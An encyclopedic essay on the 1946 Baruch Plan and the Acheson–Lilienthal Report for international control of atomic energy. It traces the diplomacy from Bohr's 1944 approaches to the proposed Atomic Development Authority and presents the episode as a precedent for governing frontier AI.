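# The Baruch Plan and the international control of atomic energy as a precedent for AI

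## The atomic monopoly and the United Nations in 1946

On 14 June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed to the United Nations that a new international body own or manage every atomic activity that could lead to a bomb. Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier and President Truman's chosen negotiator, presented the proposal, which became known as the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union rejected it, negotiations had failed by 1948, and the Soviets tested their own bomb in August 1949.

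Baruch had adapted his plan from the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, a more detailed design that the US State Department had published that March. The report was named after Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, and David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power agency, though much of the thinking came from the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer.

People working on how governments might control artificial intelligence have since studied this episode. They are mostly concerned with frontier AI, the most capable general AI models at a given time. Many of their proposals focus on compute, the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run those models. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains why 1946 is of interest. Great powers seriously discussed how to avoid an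 arms race in a new technology, and influential people inside the state that held the monopoly seriously considered giving it up. Such cases are rare, and the next best one Zaidi and Dafoe suggest is the campaign between 1920 and 1945 to put aviation under international control.

Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that the comparison with AI is imperfect. States funded and controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, whereas private companies build most AI. Governments kept the making of the bomb secret, but much AI research is public. The economic value of atomic energy was still uncertain in 1946, while AI is already valuable across the economy. The bomb had also destroyed two cities before negotiations began, and an agreement on AI might have to come before any such demonstration. Zaidi and Dafoe also caution that the failed negotiation is a single case and that one large shock might have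 changed its outcome. They prefer to draw lessons from how the people involved formed their beliefs and plans, rather than from the failure itself.

### Uranium, plutonium and the bomb

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus splits, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. If enough of the material is close together, the splitting sustains itself in a chain reaction. Materials that can sustain a chain reaction in a bomb, mainly uranium-235 and plutonium, are called fissile. In April 1947 Lilienthal showed newspaper editors a cylinder of uranium metal and told them that fission of all its atoms would release as much energy as 2,500 tons of coal. Hewlett and Duncan (1972) describe this in *Atomic Shield*, the official history of the US Atomic Energy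 Commission, a domestic agency separate from the UN Atomic Energy Commission.

Natural uranium is about 99.3 per cent uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction in a bomb, and only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, which can. There are two ways to produce fissile material from uranium ore.

One way to make bomb material is enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium. Uranium-235 and the more common uranium-238 are isotopes, forms of one element that differ in mass but behave almost identically in chemical reactions. The engineers of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, therefore had to separate them using the tiny difference in weight. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee they built, among other plants, a gaseous-diffusion plant, which pushed a uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers. The lighter molecules got through slightly faster, so the gas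 that emerged at the end was rich in uranium-235. The Hiroshima bomb used uranium-235 from Oak Ridge.

The other route is to make plutonium in a nuclear reactor, where a controlled chain reaction runs for weeks or months in a large mass of uranium. Nuclei of uranium-238 absorb some of the neutrons and then decay into plutonium. Because plutonium is a different element from uranium, workers can dissolve the used fuel and extract the plutonium chemically. The reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, produced the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb.

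A country needs much of the same equipment to make electricity from the atom as to make a bomb. Power reactors and bombs depend on the same reaction, which is slow and controlled in a reactor and takes about a millionth of a second in a bomb. A plant that enriches uranium a little for fuel can enrich it further for weapons. A reactor that burns ordinary uranium also makes plutonium, which can be used in bombs, whether or not its owner wants it. A treaty that banned only bombs would therefore leave each country with the plants, material and trained staff to make them at fairly short notice, so the negotiators of 1946 argued about mines and factories at least as much as about weapons. Mines looked especially promising as a point of control because rich ore was scarce. As late as 1947, the main source for the United States was a single mine, Shinkolobwe in the Belgian Congo.

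### The balance of power

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report stated that the United States had "a monopoly in atomic weapons" and listed its parts as stockpiles, the plants that made the ingredients and the bombs, a large body of skilled people, know-how that came only from practice, raw material and theoretical knowledge. The bombs were a small part of this monopoly. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives totals of two weapons for 1945, nine for 1946, 13 for 1947, 50 for 1948 and 170 for 1949.

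According to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002), many Americans believed that sole possession of the bomb would be enough to deter or answer any Soviet attack, unaware that General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, had only a few bombs. Groves also knew that the people who could build and assemble them were leaving for civilian jobs. Military planners wanted far more bombs than he had, and in September 1945 the air force estimated that it needed between 123 and 466, according to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog.

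Even Truman did not know how many atomic bombs the United States had until 3 April 1947. That day the members of the US Atomic Energy Commission, which had taken over the programme from the army in January, brought him a short report. It left the number of bombs blank, and Lilienthal, by then the commission's chairman, told him the figure aloud. Hewlett and Duncan describe the shock on Truman's face. The rest of the report was hardly better. None of the bombs was ready for use, the civilian assembly teams had broken up, and the soldiers who were to replace them had not finished their training. The Hanford reactors were in a precarious state and uranium was short. When Truman approved the year's production plan two weeks later, he asked Lilienthal to write in the figures and keep the document, because it was too sensitive even for the White House files.

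It seems, then, that Truman had approved the offer of June 1946 without knowing how few bombs the United States had. The country had very few weapons to surrender that summer. It was proposing to give up, in time, its lead in the plants, ore and experience that would let it build a real arsenal later. It went on to build that arsenal. In the spring of 1948 American scientists tested new designs in the Pacific that would make it possible to build more bombs, and more powerful ones. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2025) relates in *The Most Awful Responsibility* that when the commissioners briefed Truman on the results in mid-May, he remarked, "that's enough to wipe out a good part of the world". The UN negotiators had reported their deadlock earlier that month.

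The Soviet Union had the advantage in ground forces because it kept a large army in Europe while the Americans went home. The US Army shrank from more than eight million men to fewer than two million in nine months, according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*. Washington relied on the bomb to make up the difference. In *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, Wu (1972) calls the bomb a poor surrogate for troop strength because such a destructive weapon was of little use in the political contests of those years. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, fear of Soviet troops in Europe made American officials unwilling to give up the bomb until adequate international controls existed.

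The Soviet government, meanwhile, was running a crash programme to build its own bomb, which continued during the negotiations. An American show of force in July 1946 had little visible effect. The navy set off two bombs against a fleet of target ships at Bikini atoll in the Pacific, and two Soviet observers attended. One of them, Simon Peter Alexandrov, was in charge of uranium for the Soviet project. According to documents at the National Security Archive, he told an American scientist that the purpose of the test was "to frighten the Soviets" and that they were "not afraid".

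There was fierce disagreement about how long the monopoly would last. American scientists quoted in Time's *International Heads Up* in 1945 gave other countries two to five years to build a bomb. They reasoned that the most valuable secret was already out. Everyone now knew that a bomb could work, and the War Department's own published account, the Smyth report, had shown which methods led to one. Groves usually said twenty years, partly because he was counting on control of uranium ore. In December 1945 he claimed that the Combined Development Trust, an Anglo-American purchasing body, controlled 97 per cent of the world's uranium output. But the purchasing was a state secret, so he could not present this argument to his critics. Zaidi and Dafoe trace Truman's belief in a long monopoly directly to Groves.

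Many officials also wrongly assumed that a country as ruined as the Soviet Union could not afford a Manhattan Project. Zaidi and Dafoe report a calculation by the researcher Carl Shulman that puts Soviet national output in 1946 at roughly 14 times the entire cost of the American programme, so Stalin could pay for a bomb if he wanted it enough. The Soviet Union tested one four years after Hiroshima, well within the range the scientists had predicted.

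International control looked much better to people who expected the American monopoly to last four years than to people who expected twenty. With only four years left, the United States would be trading an asset that was about to lose most of its value anyway, rather than giving away a long period of supremacy.

### The Security Council and the UN Atomic Energy Commission

The United Nations was less than a year old when Baruch spoke. In the General Assembly, every member state has one vote, and the Assembly can debate and recommend but can rarely compel anyone to act. The Security Council has the main responsibility for peace under the UN Charter, and it can order sanctions or the use of force. In 1946 it had five permanent members (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) and six others that held their seats for a limited term. A decision on anything beyond procedure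 needed seven of the eleven votes, and any permanent member could veto it by voting against it.

The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over the roles of the General Assembly and the Security Council before either had published a plan. At a meeting of foreign ministers in Moscow in December 1945, the Soviets surprised the Americans by agreeing to a UN commission on atomic energy, with one amendment that would make it answer to the Security Council on matters affecting security. The Department of Energy explains that this mattered because the Assembly decided by majority and most of its members stood closer to Washington than to Moscow, while the Soviet Union had a veto in the Council.

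The UN General Assembly created the UN Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC) on 24 January 1946, in its first resolution. The resolution, *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems Raised*, gave a seat to each state on the Security Council, and to Canada, a partner in the wartime bomb project, even when it was not on the Council. The twelve members in 1946 were the Council's five permanent members and Australia, Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Mexico, the Netherlands and Poland. Only Poland sided with the Soviet Union when the commission voted.

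The resolution asked the UNAEC for specific proposals on four matters:

- the exchange of basic scientific information for peaceful ends;
- control of atomic energy, to the extent necessary to ensure that nations used it only for peaceful purposes;
- the elimination of atomic weapons, and of other weapons of mass destruction, from national armaments;
- safeguards, "by way of inspection and other means", to protect states that kept the rules against states that broke or evaded them.

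The work was to proceed in stages, each building the confidence needed for the next. But the resolution left open whether weapons should be eliminated before or after controls were in place. The United States and the Soviet Union could therefore both vote for it in January and still disagree about that order, the issue that would matter most to them in June.

The UNAEC could not put its proposals into effect. It reported to the Security Council and took directions from it on security matters, and its recommendations would need action by the Council or a treaty that governments chose to sign. The Americans could therefore win a vote in the commission without getting their plan put into effect. In December 1946 the commission endorsed a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report then went to the Security Council, where the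 Soviet Union had a veto.

### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May and August 1944 | The Danish physicist Niels Bohr urges Churchill, and then Roosevelt, to open talks with the Soviet Union on international control |
| July and August 1945 | The United States tests the first atomic bomb, then destroys Hiroshima (6 August) and Nagasaki (9 August) |
| 15 November 1945 | The United States, Britain and Canada call for a UN commission on atomic energy |
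| December 1945 | In Moscow the Soviet Union agrees to the commission |
| 24 January 1946 | The General Assembly creates the UNAEC |
| March 1946 | The State Department publishes the Acheson–Lilienthal Report; Truman appoints Baruch |
| 14 June 1946 | Baruch presents the American plan to the UNAEC |
| 19 June 1946 | The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presents a counterproposal that would ban atomic weapons first |
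| December 1946 | The UNAEC endorses the American approach, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining |
| 7 May 1948 | The UNAEC reports that its talks have reached a stalemate |
| August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb; Truman announces the fact on 23 September |
| January 1952 | The General Assembly dissolves the UNAEC and sets up a Disarmament Commission in its place |

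## Proposals to approach the Soviet Union, 1944 to January 1946

In the two years before the UNAEC was created, scientists and officials in the United States drafted several proposals for talking to the Soviet Union about the bomb. Most of them expected the Soviets to build a bomb without help, perhaps within four years, but they disagreed about how much to tell Stalin and what to ask of him. No American official presented any of these plans to Moscow in the form its author wanted. The United States made a vague remark to the Soviet government in July 1945 and, that December, invited it to help set up a commission.

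### Niels Bohr's approaches to Churchill and Roosevelt

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943, and the British government told him about the secret bomb project when he reached England. He met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August. His *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950) includes long extracts from the memorandum he wrote for Roosevelt, dated 3 July 1944.

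Bohr expected any lead in atomic weapons to be short, because the project, though immense, was smaller than anyone had expected, and scientists kept finding easier ways to produce fissile material. Unless the allies agreed in time on how to control the bomb, he wrote, a permanent danger might outweigh whatever advantage it gave its first owner. He thought no ordinary treaty would prevent a secret arms race. Each country would have to open its industry and military preparations to the others, and none would do so without a guarantee of common security in return. Bohr therefore wanted the side that was ahead to begin talks while the countries were still allies. Scientists who had known one another before the war could make the first, non-committal contacts.

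Bohr wanted the Western governments to begin by telling the Soviets that the project existed, without explaining how to build a bomb. In a supplementary memorandum of March 1945, he suggested that the first talks need only raise the question of what each government would do if atomic physics, already common knowledge in outline, developed as far as seemed likely. Ultimately, he wanted every country to have full access to scientific information and every major industrial and military enterprise to be open to international control. A standing committee of experts would recommend changes to the controls as the technology developed. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the 1944 memorandum had no specifics on verification, stages, or the fate of existing plants and weapons.

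Bohr came to call his goal an "open world", in which people everywhere would know about social conditions, industry and military preparations in every country. According to an essay in the New York Review of Books, he saw no way without such openness to control atomic energy effectively and still keep its useful applications and a free science. He pressed the idea on American statesmen again in 1946 and 1948, and made it public only in 1950.

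Churchill and Roosevelt turned Bohr down. In September 1944 they met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, and signed a short note, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944). "Tube alloys" was the British code name for the bomb project. They refused to tell the world about the project as a step towards an international agreement, and they committed their countries to full collaboration on it after the war. They also ordered enquiries into Bohr to make sure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

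Roosevelt seems to have worried more about Bohr's discretion than about his argument. Vannevar Bush, the head of the government's wartime science office, met the President on 22 September and recorded their conversation in *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944). Roosevelt wanted to know how far anyone trusted Bohr, and how Felix Frankfurter, the Supreme Court justice who had arranged Bohr's visit, knew about the project. Bush and Lord Cherwell, who attended for the British, vouched for Bohr. The next day, Bush wrote in *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) that he and General Groves saw little danger that Bohr would be indiscreet.

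But Bush misunderstood Bohr's proposal. He believed that it included using the bomb as a threat against Germany, and that Britain and America would then maintain the peace through their continued control of it. This is close to the opposite of what the July memorandum proposed, and Bush had evidently not read it. Yet he was about to make an argument similar to Bohr's.

### The Bush–Conant memorandum

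Roosevelt did not show the Hyde Park note to any of his advisers, according to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*. Bush guessed much of it anyway. On 25 September he told Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, that the President seemed to think he and Churchill could keep the bomb to themselves and use it to control the peace of the world. Bush feared that this would drive the Soviets to extraordinary secret efforts and lead to a clash in perhaps twenty years. If scientists in all countries exchanged their results, he thought, a secret military race would be much less likely. Stimson agreed that someone should explore an international agreement but doubted he could hold Roosevelt's attention long enough to discuss one. Bush offered to write a short paper that might at least make the President pause, as he recounted in a second *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944).

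He wrote it with its addressee, James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior figure in wartime research, and they finished it on 30 September. They estimated that the Soviets could have a bomb in three or four years, and said the United States could not count on monopolising the raw materials. They proposed that all countries exchange scientific information freely through an international organisation, while keeping manufacturing and military details secret. In return, the organisation's inspectors would have unimpeded access to every atomic laboratory, industrial plant and military facility in the world.

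The memorandum proposed disclosing more than Bohr's opening talks did, since it covered the whole science of the subject, and it required inspection in return. Neither Bush nor Stimson forwarded it to Roosevelt, who died in April 1945.

### The Franck Report and Potsdam

Truman learned of the bomb project only when he became President, and he knew nothing of the Hyde Park note. In May 1945 Stimson formed the Interim Committee, a group of top officials, to advise on the use of the bomb and on policy after the war. The committee's notes show that Bush and Conant gave it a memorandum on international relations. James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, wanted to press ahead with production and use the monopoly to make the Soviets more manageable. The committee tentatively sided with him and favoured keeping nuclear superiority while seeking political agreements.

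On 6 June Stimson briefed Truman on a possible system of control. Every country would publish its atomic work, and an international committee would have full power to inspect. The United States would disclose no secrets until that system existed. Stimson admitted that the Soviets might refuse. He thought the United States could then build up enough fissile material to avoid being caught helpless.

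Five days later a group of scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the émigré physicist James Franck, completed the Franck Report. They argued that the chances of international control depended on how the United States first used the bomb. If it destroyed a Japanese city without warning, other countries would find it hard to trust the United States when it then proposed to abolish such weapons. The scientists suggested demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island, which would reveal its existence and power but not its design. In return, they hoped for an international agreement, enforced either by rationing uranium ore or by accounting for the uranium at every step after it left the mine. They thought enforcement was necessary because no country could stake its existence on another's promise.

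The government did not adopt the idea. Four physicists advising the Interim Committee, including Oppenheimer, replied within days that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. But Oppenheimer and other scientists persuaded the committee to recommend something weaker. It advised Truman to tell the Soviets that the United States was working on the bomb and expected to use it against Japan, and said he might suggest later talks on making it "an aid to peace".

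Stimson argued for more caution in July, when the leaders of the three allies met at Potsdam, outside Berlin. The repression he saw in the Soviet zone disturbed him. On 21 July he gave Truman an unofficial paper, *Reflections on the Basic Problems Which Confront Us*, in which he argued that no world organisation could control atomic energy effectively if one of its dominant members was a secret-police state. He advised going slowly with any disclosure and looking for ways to use the Soviet wish to take part to win free speech and other liberties inside the Soviet Union, a larger concession than anyone had yet suggested seeking. Truman handed the paper back the next day and said he agreed with it.

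On 24 July, as a session broke up, Truman walked round the table and spoke to Stalin. Nobody has found an official record, and the recollections gathered in the State Department's *Editor's Note* differ. Truman remembered mentioning a new weapon of "unusual destructive force". Byrnes remembered Truman saying he had told Stalin that the Americans had a bomb and would use it very soon. Truman did not mention future talks. Stalin said he was glad and hoped they would make good use of it. He asked no questions, and Truman thought Stalin had not grasped the point, but Soviet spies had kept Stalin well informed about the project.

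### The argument over telling Stalin before Hiroshima

Bohr wanted the Western powers to approach the Soviet Union before the bomb existed, when they could raise the matter as friendly advice among allies. He warned in March 1945 that once one side had nearly finished its preparations, the approach might look like "an attempt at coercion", which no great nation would accept. The Chicago scientists similarly thought that a surprise attack would squander trust. Bohr also saw the approach as a test, because he thought governments could judge one another's sincerity only after they had begun to discuss what each would concede.

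Critics of this view reply that Stalin already knew. *The Manhattan Project* (1999), a short official history by F. G. Gosling, dates Soviet knowledge to as early as 1942 and adds that Bohr was aware of it. Stalin would therefore have learned nothing new from an announcement, and he could have thanked Truman, asked for more information, and carried on behind closed borders. The main reason for expecting nothing in return appears in Stimson's Potsdam paper. He doubted that a government built on secret police could be a reliable partner in control, and any Soviet promise depended on Stalin, whose successor might drop it.

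Soviet espionage also reduced the advantage of secrecy. *Roosevelt, Truman, and the Atomic Bomb* (1975), by the historian Barton Bernstein, shows that Roosevelt's security measures were directed at Russia as well as Germany from the beginning. They had failed against Russia, so by 1945 the United States would have lost almost nothing by admitting that the project existed. Stalin also knew that his allies were hiding it from him. He might have taken information and given none back under a plan that offered technical knowledge, but neither the opening talks Bohr proposed nor the Interim Committee's recommendation offered any.

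The critics have a stronger case about the next step, in which Bohr's scheme required Stalin to open his factories and military preparations to foreigners. It is much harder to believe that a timely disclosure at Potsdam would have persuaded him to do this, though that depends on what he wanted as well as on how the Americans behaved.

### Stimson's memorandum of September 1945

Less than two months after Potsdam, Stimson had changed his mind. As Byrnes prepared to meet the Soviet foreign minister, Stimson wrote in his diary that Byrnes opposed any attempt to cooperate with Stalin and looked forward to having the bomb "in his pocket" (quoted in Omnilogy's *Sharing the Atom Bomb*, 2020). Stimson told Truman that Byrnes's approach would mean a return to power politics. A week later, on 11 September, he gave Truman his alternative, the *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President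 Truman* (1945). In the covering letter he withdrew his July advice, because he now thought the Soviets would resent a demand for internal change so much that it would make an agreement less likely.

He proposed that the United States consult Britain and then go straight to Moscow with an offer:

- It would stop making and improving bombs if the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to do the same.
- It would impound its existing bombs if all three governments promised never to use one unless all of them consented.
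- It might also offer to share the future commercial and humanitarian benefits of atomic energy.

Under Stimson's proposal, the Soviet Union, which had no bombs, would have to halt its own programme. Stimson did not offer to explain how to make a bomb. He also did not ask for inspection, which Bush and Conant had put at the centre of their plan a year earlier, so his memorandum did not explain how anyone would know that the Soviets had stopped.

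He wrote that it mattered less whether the Soviets took four years or twenty to build a bomb than whether they would be willing partners once they had it. If the Americans went on negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip", the Soviets would grow more suspicious and work harder to catch up. He admitted that an early approach was a gamble on Soviet good faith and might bring a Soviet bomb a little sooner, but he thought the risk of permanently embittering relations was greater. He told Truman that the chief lesson of his long life was that "the only way you can make a man trustworthy is to trust him". He offered no evidence that this held for Stalin's government, and in July his own dealings with it had led him to the opposite conclusion.

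He stressed above all that the offer had to come directly from the United States. He expected the Soviets to take little notice of a scheme put forward by a conference full of small nations. France, China and the United Nations could join after the three main victors had agreed.

Truman took the memorandum to his cabinet on 21 September, Stimson's last day in office. Several of those present argued about whether to give the Soviets the secret of the bomb, which Stimson had not suggested. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, supported an approach to the Soviets, and James Forrestal, the Secretary of the Navy, opposed it. The press also treated the question as whether to share the secret. *Atomic Bomb Secret* (1945), a report of 24 September, suggested that Truman felt entitled to keep it from Stalin because Stalin had kept Soviet rocket guns and tanks from the Americans.

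Truman asked those present for their views in writing. Robert Patterson, who was about to succeed Stimson, backed him in *Proposed Action for Control of Atomic Bombs* and pointed out that the plan did not involve revealing how to make the weapon. Acheson also wanted to approach Moscow without substantial new disclosures, and he added terms that Stimson had left out. According to the archive summary headed *Pages 15-18 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023), he proposed a gradual exchange of scientific information and a mutual promise to stop developing weapons, with enough inspection for each side to trust the other.

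No direct approach followed. On 8 October Truman announced that the United States would not tell other countries how to produce atomic bombs. The Soviet news agency TASS relayed a Washington newspaper's prediction that the Russians would see this as pressure and work on a bomb "with redoubled energy".

Oppenheimer went to see Byrnes that month and told him that the government should have approached Stalin already. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945), Byrnes told Patterson and Forrestal on 23 October how he had replied. He had said that American representatives could hardly move about in Romania and Bulgaria, and had asked how anyone could then carry out full inspection in the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer had conceded that the situation was pretty bad. Patterson still defended Stimson's plan, but he now said it included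 a "right of visitation", which Stimson's memorandum does not mention. By then Byrnes and Patterson both assumed that any agreement needed inspection.

### From the Washington declaration to Moscow

By the end of 1945, Byrnes had come to favour cooperation. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this to his discovery that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations with the Soviets. He adopted a three-step plan that Bush had set out in a memorandum of 5 November 1945. First, a UN agency would spread scientific information and give scientists free access to basic research in all countries. Second, the UN would set up inspection, while governments gradually exchanged information about raw materials and plants and, at the end, the most secret practical know-how, for commercial use only. Third, the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. This was the first detailed American plan to proceed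 in stages and end with the surrender of the weapons. The order protected the United States because the most valuable knowledge would change hands only after inspection had begun.

In *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*, Bush and Groves tentatively suggested what to do about the American bombs in the meantime. The United States could go on producing the explosive material but announce that it would store it as metal bars instead of assembling it into bombs. Once inspection worked, it would invite the inspectors to check. The country would give up little, since it would keep the material and lose only the ability to use it without a period of preparation. Groves put his name to this proposal even though he was the firmest believer in a long monopoly.

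Truman met the British and Canadian prime ministers, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, in Washington that month, and they issued a joint declaration on 15 November. They offered to exchange basic scientific information with any country that would do the same, but would hold back detailed industrial knowledge until there were enforceable safeguards that all nations accepted. A UN commission would work out the rest in stages. The declaration omitted the Bush–Groves gesture. The three leaders also went against the advice that Stimson thought most important by settling their position without the Soviet Union and sending the question to an international body.

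Byrnes arranged to meet the Soviet and British foreign ministers in Moscow in December, and two State Department officials, Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky, led the drafting of a proposal to take there. They kept Bush's steps but allowed work on one stage to begin before the previous one was complete. Bush's plan had required the Soviets to accept working inspection before they received the practical know-how, but under the new draft the exchange of knowledge could move ahead even if inspection had stalled.

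The paper that Byrnes circulated on 18 December left out the Washington declaration's passage on stages. The Americans added it as the last paragraph two days later, according to a note to the State Department's *United States Delegation Minutes, Third Formal Session, Conference of Foreign Ministers* (1945). Byrnes asked on 23 December for it to go into the final agreement, and the resolution that created the UNAEC a month later kept the stages in sequence.

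The Soviets had put atomic energy last on the agenda and showed little interest in the stages. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, accepted the commission on 22 December but wanted it attached to the Security Council and to "work under its direction" (State Department, *United States Delegation Minutes, Sixth Formal Session, Conference of Foreign Ministers*, 1945). He also wanted the Council to approve the commission's rules and receive its reports.

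They argued about this at the Kremlin the next day, according to the State Department's *United States Delegation Minutes of an Informal Meeting, Conference of Foreign Ministers* (1945). Byrnes agreed that the commission should report to the Council but objected to the word "direction", because it might leave the commission unable to do anything without positive orders from the Council. Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, said that atomic energy was an industrial question as well as a military one and that many people in Britain wanted the commission to answer only to the General Assembly. He suggested letting the Council send the commission special instructions on matters affecting security. Molotov said he would consider this, then repeated several times that the UN Charter made the Council responsible for security. The discussion ended without agreement.

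The final terms were close to Bevin's suggestion. The New Zealand Herald's *Control of Atomic Energy* (1945) reported on 28 December that the result was controversial because it extended the veto to the new body.

The ministers had agreed on who would supervise the commission but had not discussed what either country would disclose or give up. Byrnes went home and asked Acheson to chair a committee to work out American policy on those questions.

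## The Atomic Development Authority and the line between safe and dangerous activities

Acheson's committee began with a narrow task. Byrnes appointed it on 7 January 1946 to study what controls and safeguards would protect the United States, so that the American delegate to the UNAEC would have something to work from. Its other members were Bush, Conant, Groves and John McCloy, a former Assistant Secretary of War. When they met a week later, they decided that they could not judge safeguards without a plan to attach them to, and that the UNAEC would expect the Americans to supply one. Writing it would take people who could work on little else, so on 23 January they appointed five consultants:

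- David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency, who led the group
- J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, where the bomb was designed
- Chester Barnard, president of the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company
- Charles Thomas, vice president of the chemical company Monsanto, who had run its work for the Manhattan Project
- Harry Winne, the vice president in charge of engineering policy at General Electric

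Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, later known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. They visited Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, consulted scientists, industrial experts and geologists, and met almost continuously from 25 February. They admit in the introduction that they had at first expected only to list some alternatives without recommending any. Their views started far apart, but after about a month they agreed on the essentials of a single plan. The Department of Energy credits Oppenheimer with leading them to the plan's central idea.

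Acheson's committee saw a first draft around 7 March and argued over it with the consultants, who revised it twice and finished on 16 March. The State Department published the report on 28 March, with a foreword in which Byrnes described it as a basis for public discussion and not a statement of policy. The consultants called it "a place to begin". For security reasons they left out some of the facts they had relied on, and the omissions soon caused confusion about one of their main technical claims.

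The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an international body, the Atomic Development Authority, that would carry out every dangerous atomic activity itself. Countries and companies would be free to do everything else, some of it under licence. The report concluded that inspectors alone could not stop countries from misusing their own atomic plants. But the Authority could take over the dangerous activities only if they were few and everyone could recognise them.

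### Why every route to a bomb needed uranium

The consultants thought the problem was manageable because uranium is the only substance found in nature in any quantity that can sustain a chain reaction. A body that controlled all the uranium would therefore control every route to a bomb. Control would be vastly harder, they wrote in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, if someone could get atomic energy out of clay or iron.

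The consultants also considered thorium, a metal slightly more common than uranium. Thorium cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself, but a country with a fair amount of uranium could use a uranium reaction to turn thorium into bomb material. The consultants therefore wanted the Authority to control thorium too, in case some uranium escaped its control. This would add little work because the two metals sometimes occur in the same deposits.

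The other possibility was fusion, the joining of light nuclei that powers the sun. They did not expect anyone to reproduce it on earth in the foreseeable future, but the United States exploded a fusion device six years later, in 1952. Their argument about uranium still held, because a hydrogen bomb needs an atomic bomb to set it off.

Geology was a less certain limit. The consultants acknowledged that uranium is fairly abundant across the world and prospectors would find many new sources. They relied on expert opinion that rich ore forms only under very special conditions, so the Authority would need to survey and control only a fairly small area. A government willing to pay enough could still use poor ore, and the consultants wanted the Authority to keep studying how to extract uranium from it. They did not claim this limit was permanent. They wanted arrangements that had a reasonable prospect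 of working for "the next decade or two" and that the Authority could then extend to other materials.

### Which activities counted as dangerous

Making an atomic weapon involves three main problems: obtaining the raw material, producing enough fissile material of the right quality, and turning that material into a weapon. The consultants called an activity dangerous if it solved any one of these, either as it stood or after "subtle alterations". Mining was therefore dangerous, even though a country with only a mine is far from having a bomb, and so was a power reactor that made plutonium, even if its owner wanted only electricity.

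An activity was safe if it was physically incapable of contributing to a weapon, with very little supervision and whatever its operators intended. Much of the safe list depended on denaturing, the mixing of fissile material with another isotope so that it would still fuel a reactor but be hard to use in a bomb. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* the consultants sorted the field as follows:

| Activity | Who could do it | Reason |
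|---|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | The Authority only | Supplies raw material |
| Enriching uranium | The Authority only | Produces uranium-235 |
| Running reactors that make plutonium and plants that extract it | The Authority only | Produces plutonium |
| Research and development on atomic explosives | The Authority only | Turns fissile material into weapons |
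| Using radioactive tracers in science, medicine and industry | Anyone | Adds nothing to a weapon |
| Running small research reactors on denatured fuel | Nations, and firms through them, under licence | They hold and make too little material |
| Running large power reactors on denatured fuel | Nations, and firms through them, under licence and some supervision | Turning the fuel into bombs would take years |

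The Acheson-Lilienthal report described large power reactors, of 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts, as more marginal than its other examples of safe activities. Its general rule was that an installation was safe if its material was both denatured and too little for a bomb, as long as it did not make much new bomb material. If the material met only one of those two conditions, the installation might still be safe with some supervision. An installation that used or made large amounts of material that was not denatured was dangerous.

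The consultants decided against giving the Authority a monopoly on all atomic work. A monopoly would have been simpler, but they thought it would disrupt American industry and might in time lose the whole scheme its political support. They also worried about "bureaucratic inbreeding". If universities and companies could work on tracers and small reactors, the Authority's experts would have competent outsiders to talk to and would be more likely to hear about new developments.

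The safe activities could not exist without the dangerous ones, since only the Authority's plants could make the fuel. According to the consultants, those plants would generate about one kilowatt of power as a by-product for every kilowatt from the licensed stations. The Authority would therefore produce about half of all atomic electricity, which would make a body set up for security one of the world's large power companies as well.

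### From the mine to the power station

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* describes the Authority's work in enough detail to follow a single tonne of ore through it. A tonne of ore that is 1 per cent uranium contains 10 kilograms of uranium, of which about 70 grams is uranium-235.

The Authority's geologists would survey the world for uranium, returning to any region when new knowledge made another look worthwhile. When they found a deposit, the Authority would buy or lease it, and its own staff would mine the ore. The host country would then have no claim to the uranium. Nobody else would be allowed to open a uranium mine there for any purpose, so finding one would itself be a warning.

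The Authority also owns and runs the refinery, which turns the ore into uranium metal or a uranium salt. It sells by-products such as vanadium and radium through ordinary commercial channels, supplies existing industries with the small amounts of uranium they need, and stockpiles the rest.

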